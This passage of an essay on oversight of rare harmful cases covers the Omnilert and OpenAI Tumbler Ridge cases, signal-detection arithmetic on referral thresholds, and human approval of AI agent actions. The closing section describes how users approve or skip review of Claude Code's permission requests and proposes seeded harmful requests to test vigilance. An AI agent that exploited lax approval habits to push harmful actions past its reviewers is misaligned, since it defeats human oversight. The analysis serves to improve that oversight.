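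Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They want a court to stop the schools and police from using the system until there are adequate checks and training. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit alleging that it failed to detect a gun before a fatal shooting at a school in Nashville, so it faces legal claims over both false alarms and missed detections.

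### The account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the town's secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter to the Canadian government. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold it used for telling the police.

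The letter does not establish who made the final decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the province's allegation that reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders declined. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, and retraining them would not have solved the problem.

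By the time of the letter, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria. The company could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the new rules. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban, since the attacker had opened a second account that it found only after the shooting.

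O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before the shooting. If the new rules were already in force, applying them to old cases might have alerted the police to the banned account in time. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI for such a review, covering every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. An organisation that lowers its threshold should recheck the cases it dismissed under the old one.

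OpenAI later announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect a looser criterion, more users or more real threats. To judge the new policy, one would need to know how many accounts staff reviewed, how many referrals police found credible and how often people the company had not reported went on to commit violence.

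It remains unclear what the law requires of AI companies when their systems detect alarming behaviour. British Columbia relies partly on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to protect someone a patient had threatened, but Sharma notes that no court has applied that duty to an AI company. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do in these cases.

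### What hindsight can reveal

Once people know how a case ended, they tend to think the ending was easier to predict than it was. A fairer way to judge a decision not to refer a case is to give the original evidence to new reviewers who do not know the outcome, mixed in with similar cases that ended harmlessly. If most of the reviewers would refer the case, the original decision was probably poor.

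Missing a real case, even with tragic results, does not prove that the rule was wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's staff review 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, that five belong to people who will carry out an attack, and that the messages allow a d' of 1.5.

| Rule for telling the police | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, criterion +2 | 0.5 of 5 | 30 |
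| Looser, criterion +1 | 2 of 5 | 400 |

Under the strict rule, the company would usually fail to report four or five attackers, even if every reviewer applied the rule correctly. The looser rule refers 1.5 more attackers on average, along with 370 more harmless people. It is worth adopting if reporting one more attacker justifies about 250 needless referrals. Many people would accept that, but a needless police response can do a lot of harm, as the Kenwood students know. The benefit also depends on whether the police can act effectively on a referral.

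Hindsight can distort the Kenwood case too. If the student had been holding a gun, the principal's call might have looked brave and the cancellation negligent. But some findings do not depend on how either case ended. A cancellation that a user can easily overlook is a design fault, and OpenAI should have had a procedure for applying new criteria to old flags even if no attack had followed.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

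People now also oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or running programs. Many agents prompt the user for permission before a potentially risky step. The user is again an operator trying to detect a rare case, here a harmful action.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. An approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and that two users each reject 70, so both approve 93%. One catches nine of the harmful requests and rejects 61 harmless ones, which gives a d' of about 2.8. The other rejects requests at random, catches fewer than one harmful request on average and has a d' of 0. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 10 harmful requests and so approve 99%.

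Some users stop reviewing individual steps. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, also from 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be a sensible use of attention, but the interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions they missed.

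Seeded requests could measure this. The software would occasionally request permission for something that a careful user should refuse, such as deleting files outside the project, and would block the action if the user approved it. Testing one user would take about 100 seeded requests, which means 10,000 requests in total if one in 100 were seeded. Pooling results from many users would give an average much sooner, though it could hide a minority who approve everything.
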